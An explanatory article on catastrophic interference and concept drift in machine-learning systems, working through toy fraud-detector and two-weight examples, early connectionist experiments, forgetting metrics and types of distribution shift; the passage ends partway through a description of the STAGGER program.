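# Catastrophic inference and concept drift in learning systems deployed in changing contexts

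## What changes when a trained model meets a new context

Catastrophic interference and concept drift are two ways a machine-learning system can get worse after deployment. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the system's inputs and the correct outputs. The system itself doesn't change, so its answers go out of date. Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is a large and abrupt loss of earlier abilities when the system is trained on new data. Both matter mostly for systems that stay in service for a long time.

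One example is a card-fraud detector (the figures below are illustrative, not data from a real bank). The detector uses facts about each purchase, such as the amount, shop and country, to estimate the probability that the purchase is fraudulent. The bank blocks the purchase if that probability passes a threshold. The detector learns how to estimate the probability from several years of the bank's past purchases, each labelled "fraud" or "honest".

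### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The rule is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large neural network has billions of weights, but a toy detector needs only two, w and b. Let x be 1 if the customer's card was abroad at the time of the purchase and 0 if it was at home. The detector computes a score, s = w·x + b, and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

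Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(p) when the purchase was fraudulent and −ln(1 − p) when it was honest. This loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as the system becomes more confident in a wrong one. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* explains that training minimises the loss with respect to the weights, moving the system through the space of possible weights to a region where it classifies most of the training data correctly.

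The usual way to get there is gradient descent. The computer works out how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose both weights start at zero, so the detector gives every purchase a fraud probability of 0.5, and the first training example is a fraudulent purchase abroad. The slope is p − 1 = −0.5 for both weights. With η = 1, both weights rise to 0.5, the probability for purchases abroad rises to 0.73, and the loss on this example falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But b also enters the score for purchases at home, so their probability rises to 0.62, even though the example was a purchase abroad. The loss on an honest purchase at home therefore rises from 0.69 to 0.97.

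Ordinary training mixes the order of the examples, so this side effect does little harm. The next few examples include legitimate purchases at home, which lower b again. If the examples instead arrive in groups, one class after another, later steps will probably conflict with the direction of earlier ones, according to *Controlled Forgetting*. The network then optimises only for the current task at each step, even if the error on older tasks rises.

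### The assumption of one fixed distribution

Statisticians treat the purchases as draws from a joint probability distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct output. This distribution equals P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each kind of purchase occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely a purchase of that kind is to be fraudulent. The mixed order reflects the standard assumption that every example, in both training and deployment, is an independent draw from the same P(X,Y). Statisticians call such examples "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed".

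The bank wants a low expected loss, meaning the average loss over all the purchases that P(X,Y) could produce, including next month's. But it can only compute the average over the purchases on file, so it sets some of them aside, trains the detector on the rest, and tests it on the ones it set aside. If the i.i.d. assumption holds, the test result is a fair estimate of the expected loss, and the estimate improves as the test set grows. If the assumption fails, the result still holds for last year's purchases, but the bank has no particular reason to expect the same loss next month.

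Taken strictly, the i.i.d. assumption is false for a fraud detector from the first day. A thief with a stolen card number tends to use it several times in a row, so transactions are not independent. Shopping habits change, and thieves drop the tricks that banks have learned to catch, so transactions do not all come from one distribution either. IEEE's *Concept drift* links the subject to data streams because observations keep arriving and nobody can keep assuming they are i.i.d. The assumption can still be harmless for years if the distribution changes slowly enough.

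### What counts as context

Context is whatever lies outside the current input and affects which answer is right. For the detector, that could be the time of year, the country, the methods thieves currently use, or the bank's policy on whether a purchase that a customer's teenage son made without asking counts as fraud. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, say an agent's context may include the environment, other agents, and cultural artifacts such as language and technology. What counts as context depends on how the system is designed. If the bank adds the date to the detector's inputs, the time of year becomes part of X and is no longer context in this sense.

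When the date is missing from the data, the detector can only learn an average fraud rate across months. Suppose that 1 in 200 purchases of a certain kind abroad is fraudulent in August, when customers travel, and 1 in 20 in February. If half of the training examples of this kind come from each month, the detector's best single estimate is 2.75 per cent, which is too high for August and too low for February. Now the bank sells the detector to a firm whose customers behave all year as the bank's own customers do in February. The fraud rate under each pattern of behaviour is unchanged, but every purchase now follows the February pattern, so P(Y|X) for these purchases rises from 2.75 to 5 per cent. A change of context usually affects a model in this way, as a shift in the distribution whose cause the data don't record.

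### Frozen models and updated models

After training, the bank can freeze the detector, leaving its weights unchanged until someone installs a replacement. Or it can keep updating the detector, for instance by running more steps of gradient descent each night on the purchases labeled that day. Learning from a sequence of data without retraining from scratch on all of it is called continual learning. Many real systems fall between the two, staying frozen for months before being retrained.

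Interference cannot affect a frozen detector, because its weights don't change, but drift can. For example, a bank may train a fraud detector when 1 in 100 small online purchases of gift cards is fraudulent. The detector gives these purchases a 1 per cent probability of fraud, and the bank lets them through. Then a few gangs discover that gift cards are an easy way to turn stolen card numbers into money, and the rate climbs to 20 in 100. The detector's inputs for these purchases are the same as before, so it still gives them a probability of 1 per cent, and the bank misses 200 frauds in every thousand instead of 10.

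*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds that a person has to notice a pattern in the errors before anyone can diagnose concept drift. That is too strong as a general statement, because statistical drift detectors can raise an alarm with nobody watching. However, a detector is software separate from the frozen model, and someone has to add it.

(The word "drift" has a wider use too. IEEE applies it to any change in P(X,Y), including a change only in which purchases occur, and reserves "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). Only a change in P(Y|X) requires the boundary between blocked and permitted purchases to move.)

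Nightly updates would deal with the gift cards. After enough new examples, the weights settle around the new rate. But the updates also break the mixed order of examples that gradient descent relied on. Suppose that for a month nearly all the newly labelled fraud is gift-card fraud. Every step then reduces the loss on gift cards, and no step accounts for cloned cards at petrol stations, which thieves still use.

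Deep neural networks, which have many layers, can abruptly lose nearly all their ability to do earlier sub-tasks after only a few training iterations on the current one, according to *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019). The study lists gesture recognition, network traffic analysis and object recognition in mobile robots as settings where engineers need to update a network on site. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) notes that language models are also vulnerable, typically when developers fine-tune them (train them further on a narrower set of data) on one task or dataset after another.

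However, a model does not have to be large or deep to fail this way. According to *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, the failure can occur in any learning algorithm that updates shared weights from the error on the current batch of data and ignores past batches. The toy detector, with its two weights, fits that description.

It is less clear whether a real bank would see a "near-complete" loss. The 2019 experiments used image tasks in two separate parts, one after the other, whereas a day's purchases are usually a mix of many kinds. A milder and slower loss seems more likely at a bank, which might make it harder to spot.

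Drift leaves the detector with a rule that has become wrong, whereas interference makes it lose a rule that would still be right. An updated detector can have both problems at once, because customers take weeks to report some frauds, so its labels always lag behind the thieves' current methods.

### The stability–plasticity trade-off

A system that stays in service must take in new data and keep what it learned before. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity trade-off or dilemma. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* places it in a network's connections, which must be plastic enough to learn new data and stable enough to protect old memories. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* applies the same requirement to any distributed memory, biological or artificial.

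Taking smaller steps reduces the side effect, but it reduces the learning by about the same factor. In the toy detector with η = 1, the single fraudulent purchase abroad raised the probability for purchases abroad by 0.23 and, as a side effect, the probability for purchases at home by 0.12. With η = 0.1 the rises are 0.025 and 0.0125, so the ratio between them barely changes. At η = 0 the side effect disappears, but the detector is frozen and no longer learns.

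*Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* calls the trade-off inherent. A network that loses one task while training on the next can learn both if the training interleaves them, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) takes as proof that limited capacity is not to blame. "Inherent" is therefore misleading if it suggests that no weights can serve both tasks, but it is accurate in the sense that training on the new data alone tends not to lead to such weights.

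When a system does not have to learn inside a device, engineers often store the new examples, shuffle them together with the old ones and retrain on everything. This makes the training data i.i.d. again, as *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) explains. It takes storage and computing time, and it works only if the old data still exist, which they often don't. Health services and banks, for example, may have to delete personal records after a time. *Catastrophic Forgetting*, a page by Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian directorate of health, lists learning in sequence without access to the old data as one cause of the problem.

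Drift creates a further problem with shuffling old and new data together. The old file contains many gift-card purchases from when 1 in 100 was fraudulent. If the bank mixes equal numbers from before and after the change, the best single estimate of the fraud rate is 10.5 per cent, about half the current rate. The shuffled data have one fixed distribution, but it is an average of the old and new ones, and tomorrow's purchases will not come from it. The bank should keep its old data to guard against interference but discard some of it to cope with drift, and gradient descent does not determine which data to discard.

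### The phrase "catastrophic inference"

Most writers use "catastrophic interference" and "catastrophic forgetting" interchangeably for a network's loss of task A while it learns task B, a phenomenon that McCloskey and Cohen introduced in 1989. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) uses only "forgetting" for this loss. It uses "interference" for cases where a robot trains on both tasks at once and gets stuck with weights that solve only one. The distinction is reasonable, but it is not common usage.

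"Catastrophic inference" seems to have no established definition. It is best taken as a variant of "catastrophic interference", quite possibly one that began as a mistake. The wording is unfortunate because interference happens when a model's weights change, while "inference" in machine learning already means running a trained model on an input to get an answer, which doesn't change the weights.

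A separate meaning of "catastrophic inference" might have appeared in the debate over whether intelligence is a single general capacity or a collection of context-dependent ones. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) covers that debate at length but doesn't use the terms "catastrophic inference", "catastrophic interference" or "concept drift". The closest it comes is a remark that the desert ant's method of finding its way home would be "catastrophically suboptimal" in a forest, which is about an animal in the wrong habitat and involves no retraining.

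## Catastrophic interference, when new learning overwrites old

McCloskey and Cohen encountered catastrophic interference in 1989 while training a small neural network to add, using a procedure modelled on the way children learn sums. They first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 1 + 9, and 2 + 1 to 9 + 1) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, such as 2 + 5 and 8 + 2, and continued to test it on the ones facts.

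The network in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Hidden units are those between the input and output units. Each unit holds a number called its activation. The input activations encode the addition problem, and every later unit computes its activation from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a row of 12, so 3 and 4 shared two units and 3 and 8 shared none. An answer counted as right if the output was closer to the pattern for the correct sum than to the pattern for any other.

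After one training pass through the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100 to 57 per cent. It fell to 30 per cent after a second pass and to zero after about 15. Accuracy fell at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. Nothing in the twos contradicts the ones (1 + 5 is still 6), so the damage came entirely from the way training changed the weights.

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* explains that McCloskey and Cohen used the word "catastrophic" because people don't forget like this. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood asked people to memorise pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the old adjectives gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent task, with an extra input pattern to mark which list a question belonged to. The network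 forgot the first list almost completely, and it tended to produce answers from the new list even when the extra input marked the old one. They tried more hidden units, different learning rates, longer training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these brought the problem under control.

### How much the network really lost

Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the arithmetic network the same year. They removed the overlap between the two sets, which left 16 problems in each, and averaged the results over five runs. After 40 passes through the ones problems, the network answered all 16 correctly. That number fell to 8.6 after a single pass through the twos problems and to 2.8 after five. The effect was real, but they thought McCloskey and Cohen had overstated it.

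One reason was that a low test score can hide knowledge that is still in the weights. Psychologists look for such knowledge in people by measuring "savings", because people usually relearn a forgotten list faster than they learn a new one. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained ten networks on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of ones and "threes", which were new. The networks got 12.5 per cent of the ones right before training on the mixture, 86.3 per cent after three passes through it, and 97.5 per cent after five.

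However, the networks did about as well on the threes during those first five passes, so some of the speed probably came from what all addition problems have in common. Over the first 25 passes, the networks did make significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, whereas networks that learned both sets together from the start showed no such difference. The earlier learning therefore produced some savings, though perhaps less than the jump from 12.5 to 97.5 per cent suggests.

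The other reason was the training schedule. Children's worksheets mix old problems with new. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore phased in new problems as they phased out old problems, over five stages of ten passes each. The third stage, for example, had one set of ones, two sets of twos and one set of threes. When new problems arrived, the network got slightly worse at the ones but recovered within a few passes, and by the fourth stage the dip was noticeably smaller. The fifth stage included no ones. Thirty-five passes after their last appearance, with 2,730 training examples of other problems in between, the network still got 91 per cent of them right.

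That is a good answer to McCloskey and Cohen about how children learn arithmetic. It is less reassuring for the bank with the nightly updates, because thieves have no reason to repeat their old methods in the proportions the system would need to retain what it learned. A month of gift-card fraud is closer to McCloskey and Cohen's training schedule than to a worksheet. Still, the network retained most of the ones through 35 passes without practicing them, so a system may not need constant practice on everything it has learned.

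### Ratcliff's memory experiments

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks on a standard psychology task in which a person studies a list of items one at a time and later says whether a given item was on the list. Ratcliff used networks based on the "encoder" model, which learn to reproduce their input at their output. If the output closely matches the input, the network counts as having recognised the item.

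These networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined or went up and down, whereas people generally get better at this with more study. A likely explanation is that a network trained to copy enough different patterns can eventually copy almost anything, including items it wasn't trained on, so it treats everything as familiar.

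The objection about unrealistic schedules is weaker for recognition experiments. Hetherington and Seidenberg accept that these experiments do present items in strict sequence, and too quickly for people to rehearse much. People cope with that schedule much better than Ratcliff's networks did.

### Overlapping representations

A network represents each input as a pattern of activations in its hidden layer. French (1991) argues in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that interference results directly from overlap between these patterns. If two inputs rely on the same hidden units, they also share weights, so training on one changes the network's output for the other.

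French measures the overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. Suppose one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero.

Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words and trained it further on "pint" alone. The network got worse at pronouncing "tint", which has nearly the same spelling but a different vowel sound. Two more training examples of "tint" brought the error on that word below its original level.

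A look-up table stores each entry separately, so adding one doesn't change the others. But it has no output for an input it hasn't stored. A network can often handle new inputs because it uses the same weights for similar ones, but this sharing also makes it vulnerable to interference.

To test the idea, French trained networks with eight hidden units on 11 associations between patterns, and then on one new association. He then picked one of the original 11 and counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn it. An ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. In other networks, he "sharpened" the hidden patterns during training by slightly raising the activation of the most active units and lowering the rest. Sharpening one unit cut the average to 81 cycles, and sharpening two cut it to 53. The average rose to 175 with three units and to 326 with four, about the same as the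 ordinary network. In general, networks relearned faster when their hidden patterns overlapped less.

This is decent evidence that overlap matters, at least in a very small network. The figure of 330 may be too low, because French stopped every run at 500 cycles. He also calls the trade-off between interference and generalisation inevitable, but he had not yet measured whether sharpened networks generalise less well, as he expected.

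### What a training step on one task does to another

Call the old task A and the new task B, with losses L_A and L_B. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. A step of gradient descent on task B changes the weights by

Δw = −η ∇L_B

If the step is small, the loss on A changes by roughly the slope of L_A for each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights. That sum is the dot product ∇L_A·Δw. Substituting the step gives

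ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A·∇L_B

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on B also reduces the loss on A. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the loss on A doesn't change, to a first approximation. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the loss on A rises.

We can check the formula on the toy fraud detector from the previous section. With both weights at zero, the slopes are (−0.5, −0.5) for a fraudulent purchase abroad and (0, 0.5) for an honest purchase at home, so their dot product is −0.25. With η = 1, the formula predicts that a step on the fraudulent purchase raises the loss on the honest one by 0.25. The actual rise was 0.28. The formula is slightly off because the step isn't very small.

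Successive updates for a new task tend to move the weights in the same direction, towards a solution for that task, so their effects on old tasks add up. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* recounts that in 1986 Hinton and colleagues thought these many small effects might mostly cancel out. That would be reasonable if the dot products between the new task's updates and the old tasks' gradients were positive about as often as negative.

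The formula also underestimates forgetting when the network has learned A perfectly. The loss on A is then at its minimum and all its slopes are zero, so the formula predicts that the next step will have no effect on it. But the step moves the weights away from the minimum, and the curvature of the loss makes it rise slightly. After that step, the slopes of L_A are no longer zero, so later steps also have a first-order effect.

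### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a model with two weights and an output of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Like the fraud detector, it is invented. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 1, and Task B has input (1, 0) and target 0. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, so its gradient is the error (output minus target) times the input.

The model starts with weights (0, 0) and trains on A. Both inputs are 1, so both weights rise equally and stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. The model then trains on B. Its output for B is 0.5, which is too high. B's second input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and it falls until the weights are (0, 0.5). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

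The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, but training on B didn't reach them because B's data contains no information about the second weight. The first weight had to fall by 0.5, and keeping A correct would have required the second to rise by the same amount, which only an example of A could have shown.

With η = 0.1, the first step on B lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises the loss on A from zero to 0.00125, although the first-order formula predicts no change. Before the second step, the gradients are (−0.05, −0.05) for A and (0.45, 0) for B, with a dot product of −0.0225. The formula now predicts a rise of 0.00225, but curvature brings the actual rise to about 0.0033.

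Going back and forth between the tasks fixes the problem, even if each round of training runs until its task is completely solved:

| Trained on | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

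Each full round halves the remaining distance to (0, 1), and after ten rounds the output for A stays above 0.999 even immediately after training on B. The dips get smaller, much as they did when Hetherington and Seidenberg phased in new sums. The network also shows savings. When it first returns to A, its error starts at 0.5 instead of 1, because training on B did not change the second weight.

The example also makes French's idea more precise. A training step on B changes the output for A by −η times the error on B times the dot product of the two inputs, which is 1 here. If B's input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been zero, and training on B would never have changed the output for A. In a larger network, the same holds for the weights between the hidden layer and the output, with hidden activations in place of inputs. French's measure differs slightly from a dot product,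 but for activations between 0 and 1 the two are zero in exactly the same cases.

In the expression, interference depends on the error on B as well as on overlap, whereas French suggested that it is directly proportional to overlap. A new example that the network already gets almost right does little harm, however much its pattern overlaps with the old ones.

### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually train a model on a sequence of tasks and test it on all of them. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i, and let T be the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean score over all tasks at the end:

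average accuracy = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T

Average accuracy can mislead on its own. Suppose one model ends with 0 per cent accuracy on an old task and 100 per cent on a new one, while another ends with the reverse. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* points out that both have an average accuracy of 50 per cent, even though the first has completely forgotten the old task and the second has learned nothing of the new one.

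Backward transfer separates them. For every task except the last, it takes the accuracy at the end minus the accuracy just after the model learned that task, and averages the differences:

backward transfer = {[a(T, 1) − a(1, 1)] + … + [a(T, T−1) − a(T−1, T−1)]} / (T − 1)

The forgetful model has a backward transfer of −100 percentage points, while the rigid one has zero. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication, accuracy on the ones fell from 100 to 17.5 per cent after five passes through the twos, a backward transfer of −82.5 points. A positive value means later training improved performance on earlier tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes positive backward transfer as particularly hard to achieve with deep networks.

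A model that never learns anything can have a backward transfer of zero, so researchers also report learning accuracy, the score on each task straight after training on it. The significance of a fall in accuracy also depends on the score a model could get by guessing. A fall from 100 to 50 per cent is a total loss if every question has two possible answers, but only a partial loss if there are ten.

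### Three ways to set the test

The amount of interference also depends on what the model has to work out at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. For example, a model might learn first from pictures of cats and chickens, then from pictures of dogs and ducks.

- In task-incremental learning, the model knows which group a picture comes from. It only has to answer "cat or chicken?" or "dog or duck?".
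- In domain-incremental learning, the model doesn't know the group, but the possible answers stay the same throughout. The question is "mammal or bird?".
- In class-incremental learning, the model has to choose between all four animals, including pairs such as cats and dogs that never appeared together in training.

Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on purchases in one country and then in another. The setting is task-incremental if the detector always receives the country as input, and domain-incremental if it must separate fraud from honest purchases without that input. The setting is class-incremental if the detector must identify the type of fraud from a list that grows as thieves invent new methods.

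The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* compares all three on the same stream of data from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers divided the digits into five pairs, which arrived one after another with gradual transitions, and the first pair came back at the end. The figures below are average test accuracies over 20 runs. "Joint training" means training on all the data together, which gives a rough idea of the best possible score.

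| Setting | Question | Guessing | Stream, no protection | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of a known pair? | 50% | 97.21% | 99.59% |
| Domain-incremental | Odd or even? | 50% | 74.77% | 98.60% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 10% | 43.06% | 98.13% |

The gap to joint training is about 2 points in the easiest setting and 55 in the hardest, even though both use the same pictures in the same order. So readers can't interpret a claim that a model "forgets little" without knowing the setting. The scores would probably be lower if the pairs had arrived in strict blocks and the first pair had not come back.

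Task-incremental learning has a trivial solution, which is to train a separate network for each task and use the task's label to pick the right one. This rules out interference entirely. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the difficulty is in letting tasks share what they have in common without adding a whole new network for each one. Class-incremental learning is hard because the model has to distinguish classes that never appeared together in training, and protecting its old answers doesn't teach it to do that.

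### Gradual forgetting and loss of plasticity

A model can also lose old abilities gradually. Backward transfer measures only the size of the loss, not its speed. A fall of 40 points might happen within the first hundred new examples or accumulate over a year of updates. To tell these apart, someone has to test the model on the old tasks repeatedly during training and plot the scores. There is no standard threshold between sudden and gradual loss. A bank whose model loses 40 points slowly ends up with the same loss, but has more chances to notice it along the way.

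Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a model gets worse at learning anything new but doesn't necessarily lose its old abilities. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* notes that Dohare and colleagues showed that training deep networks on one task after another can cause a substantial loss of plasticity. When this happens, the accuracy the model reaches as it learns each new task keeps falling, even when the later tasks are no harder. The clearest check is to train a fresh network on the latest task alone. If the fresh network learns it well and the continually trained one doesn't, the task itself isn't the cause.

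A single hidden unit shows one way this could happen. Suppose the unit uses the same S-shaped function that turned the detector's score into a probability. The slope of that function is a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation, and gradient descent multiplies the changes to the unit's incoming weights by this slope. The slope falls from 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 to 0.0099 at 0.99, which is about 25 times smaller. If earlier tasks have pushed many units close to 0 or 1 for nearly every input, the network will learn slowly from then on, whatever the new data contain.

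Loss of plasticity also calls for a different response. Mixing old examples into the training data can protect old abilities, but it does not obviously restore a unit that has stopped updating.

### Language models and "spurious forgetting"

When a fine-tuned language model gets worse at a task, it is harder to tell what it has lost than it was with the arithmetic network, which had a fixed set of output units that were always read the same way. A language model answers in free text, so its score depends both on what it can do and on how it responds to a particular prompt. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of short replies to customers, and the model then does worse at arithmetic. It may have lost some of its ability to calculate, or it may have learned to reply in one line and so no longer writes out the intermediate steps that used to lead it to the right answer.

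"Spurious forgetting" is the second possibility, in which the ability survives but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. It is closely related to the savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for in 1989. Suppose another toy network stores 100 unrelated facts, each as a number. Its answer to each question is the sum of one weight shared by all the facts and one weight specific to that fact. An answer counts as right if it is within 0.25 of the correct number. Unrelated training then lowers the shared weight by 0.5, which makes every answer 0.5 too low. The score drops from 100 per cent to zero, although 100 of the 101 weights haven't changed.

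When gradient descent retrains the network on just nine of the facts, it raises the shared weight by 0.45 and each of the nine individual weights by 0.05. The outputs for those nine facts are exactly right again, and the outputs for the other 91 are only 0.05 too low, so the score returns to 100 per cent. The retraining data contained nothing about those 91 facts, so the network must have retained them even when its score had dropped.

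This suggests a stricter test than the 1989 one, which used the same sums for retraining and testing. A developer can retrain the model on a few old examples and test it on others that the retraining can't have taught it. If the model recovers facts such as phone numbers that weren't in the retraining, that is strong evidence that the knowledge survived. Recovering a skill such as arithmetic is weaker evidence, because a capable model might learn the skill anew from a few examples. The developer would then need a comparison model that never had the skill, just as Hetherington and Seidenberg needed the threes.

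The results from the small networks of 1989 and 1990 are a reason not to treat a lower benchmark score after fine-tuning as a direct measure of lost ability, though they can't be used to estimate how much of a language model's decline is interference and how much is spurious. The distinction matters because a better prompt or a few examples may be enough to correct a changed habit, while restoring a lost ability requires retraining. It also matters when a developer fine-tunes a model to remove a dangerous ability, because a model that scores zero might still have the ability and only have stopped responding to the usual prompt.

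## Concept drift, when the rule to be predicted changes

McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot sums it had learned because training changed its weights, although the correct answers stayed the same. In concept drift, the correct answers change, though the weights may not.

The term "concept drift" comes from early work in artificial intelligence. Psychologists held that someone has mastered a concept, such as "triangle", once they can tell examples of it from everything else. According to a Carnegie Mellon lecture, for a program that means learning a mapping from inputs to "yes" or "no". If the concept changes over time, the correct mapping changes too.

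### The definition

Let P_t(X,Y) be the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs at time t. It splits into the same two factors as before:

P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y|X)

Concept drift has occurred between two times if P_t(Y|X) has changed for at least some inputs. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) start from a wider definition, also used by IEEE, in which any change in P_t(X,Y) counts. They use "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), but the term is best avoided because earlier writers they list gave it other meanings, including one in which the decision boundary moves.

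The definition sets no minimum size for a change, so a fraud rate that goes from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent has drifted even if the difference would affect none of the bank's decisions. Gama and colleagues therefore also ask whether a change affects the decision and whether anyone could detect it from the inputs without knowing the correct answers.

### Three kinds of shift in numbers

Suppose the bank trained its fraud detector when 200 of every 1,000 purchases were abroad. Of those, 20 were fraudulent, as were 8 of the 800 purchases at home. The detector learned exactly the right probabilities, 10 per cent and 1 per cent. The bank blocks anything above 5 per cent, so it blocks every purchase abroad. (That would be a terrible policy for a real bank, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

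Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.) The school holidays begin and customers travel more:

| Fraudulent purchases | Before | After covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| At home | 8 of 800 (1%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |

The detector's probabilities are still right. The overall fraud rate has risen from 2.8 to 6.4 per cent, but only because the riskier kind of purchase has become more common.

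Label shift is a change in how often each output occurs, while the inputs that go with each output keep their pattern. Thieves get hold of a new batch of card numbers and make 2.25 times as many purchases, in the same places as before. Honest customers carry on as usual:

| Fraudulent purchases | Before | After label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 20 of 200 (10%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |
| At home | 8 of 800 (1%) | 18 of 810 (2.2%) |

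About 71 per cent of frauds are abroad both before and after, so P(X|Y) hasn't changed. But P(Y|X) has, and the detector's probabilities are now too low. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of fraud given X = [P(X|fraud) / P(X|honest)] × [P(fraud) / P(honest)]

The first ratio stays fixed under label shift, so the odds of fraud rise by the same factor for every kind of purchase. Here they rise from 1:9 to 1:4 abroad and from 1:99 to 1:44 at home, a factor of 2.25 in both cases. A bank that knows the new fraud rate can correct the whole detector by multiplying its odds by this factor.

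Label shift therefore usually also counts as concept drift, if concept drift means any change in P(Y|X). The exception is when the input fully determines the label. Gama and colleagues imagine a reader who follows a stream of property news while looking for a home. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday homes aren't. If a crisis leads to more articles about dwelling houses, relevant articles become more common, but each article is as relevant as before. P(Y|X) changes when the reader buys a house and starts looking for somewhere to go on holiday.

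Carnegie Mellon separates the categories by defining concept drift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, or a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. The next table satisfies both. The thieves move from foreign shops to domestic ones, and nothing else changes:

| Fraudulent purchases | Before | After concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 20 of 200 (10%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| At home | 8 of 800 (1%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |

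A monthly summary would show no change in the number of purchases of each kind or in the total of 28 frauds. But the detector still blocks the 200 purchases abroad, so it now stops 4 frauds instead of 20 and lets 24 through at home instead of 8.

It is tempting to look for drift by watching whether the model's loss rises. The toy detector shows why this can go wrong. The table gives its average loss, using the logarithmic loss from the first section, next to the loss of a detector that the bank has retrained on plenty of new data:

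| Situation | Frozen detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Covariate shift | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Label shift | 0.206 | 0.192 |
| Concept drift | 0.148 | 0.127 |

The biggest rise in the first column comes from covariate shift, even though nothing is wrong with the detector. Purchases abroad are harder to classify and there are more of them, so retraining doesn't help. The gap between the two columns shows whether the model is out of date much better than the rise in the first column does.

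The gap isn't a perfect guide either. This detector had learned the exact probability for each kind of purchase, but a real one may have been trained on few purchases abroad, or may be too simple to fit both kinds well. Covariate shift can then also open a gap that retraining would close.

### How drift unfolds over time

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, give the example of a fox that has to revise its idea of prey as a rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and white in winter. If the fox meets white and brown rabbits mixed together, it should learn "white or brown". If it meets all the white ones first, it should learn "white" and later change that to "brown".

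The rabbit examples could be the same in both cases and differ only in their order. If someone shuffles them to guard against interference and doesn't record the dates, the file still contains both kinds of rabbit but has no record of the seasons.

Schlimmer and Granger wrote a program called STAGGER to follow such changes. It gave every feature two weights, one for when the feature is present and one for when it is absent:

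presence weight = P(feature | positive example) / P(feature | negative example)

absence weight = P(no feature | positive example) / P(no feature | negative example)

If a feature occurs in 3 of 10 positive examples and 1 of 10 negative ones, its presence multiplies the odds that a new example is positive by 3, and its absence multiplies them by 7/9. The program also combined features into longer descriptions, such as "small and red".

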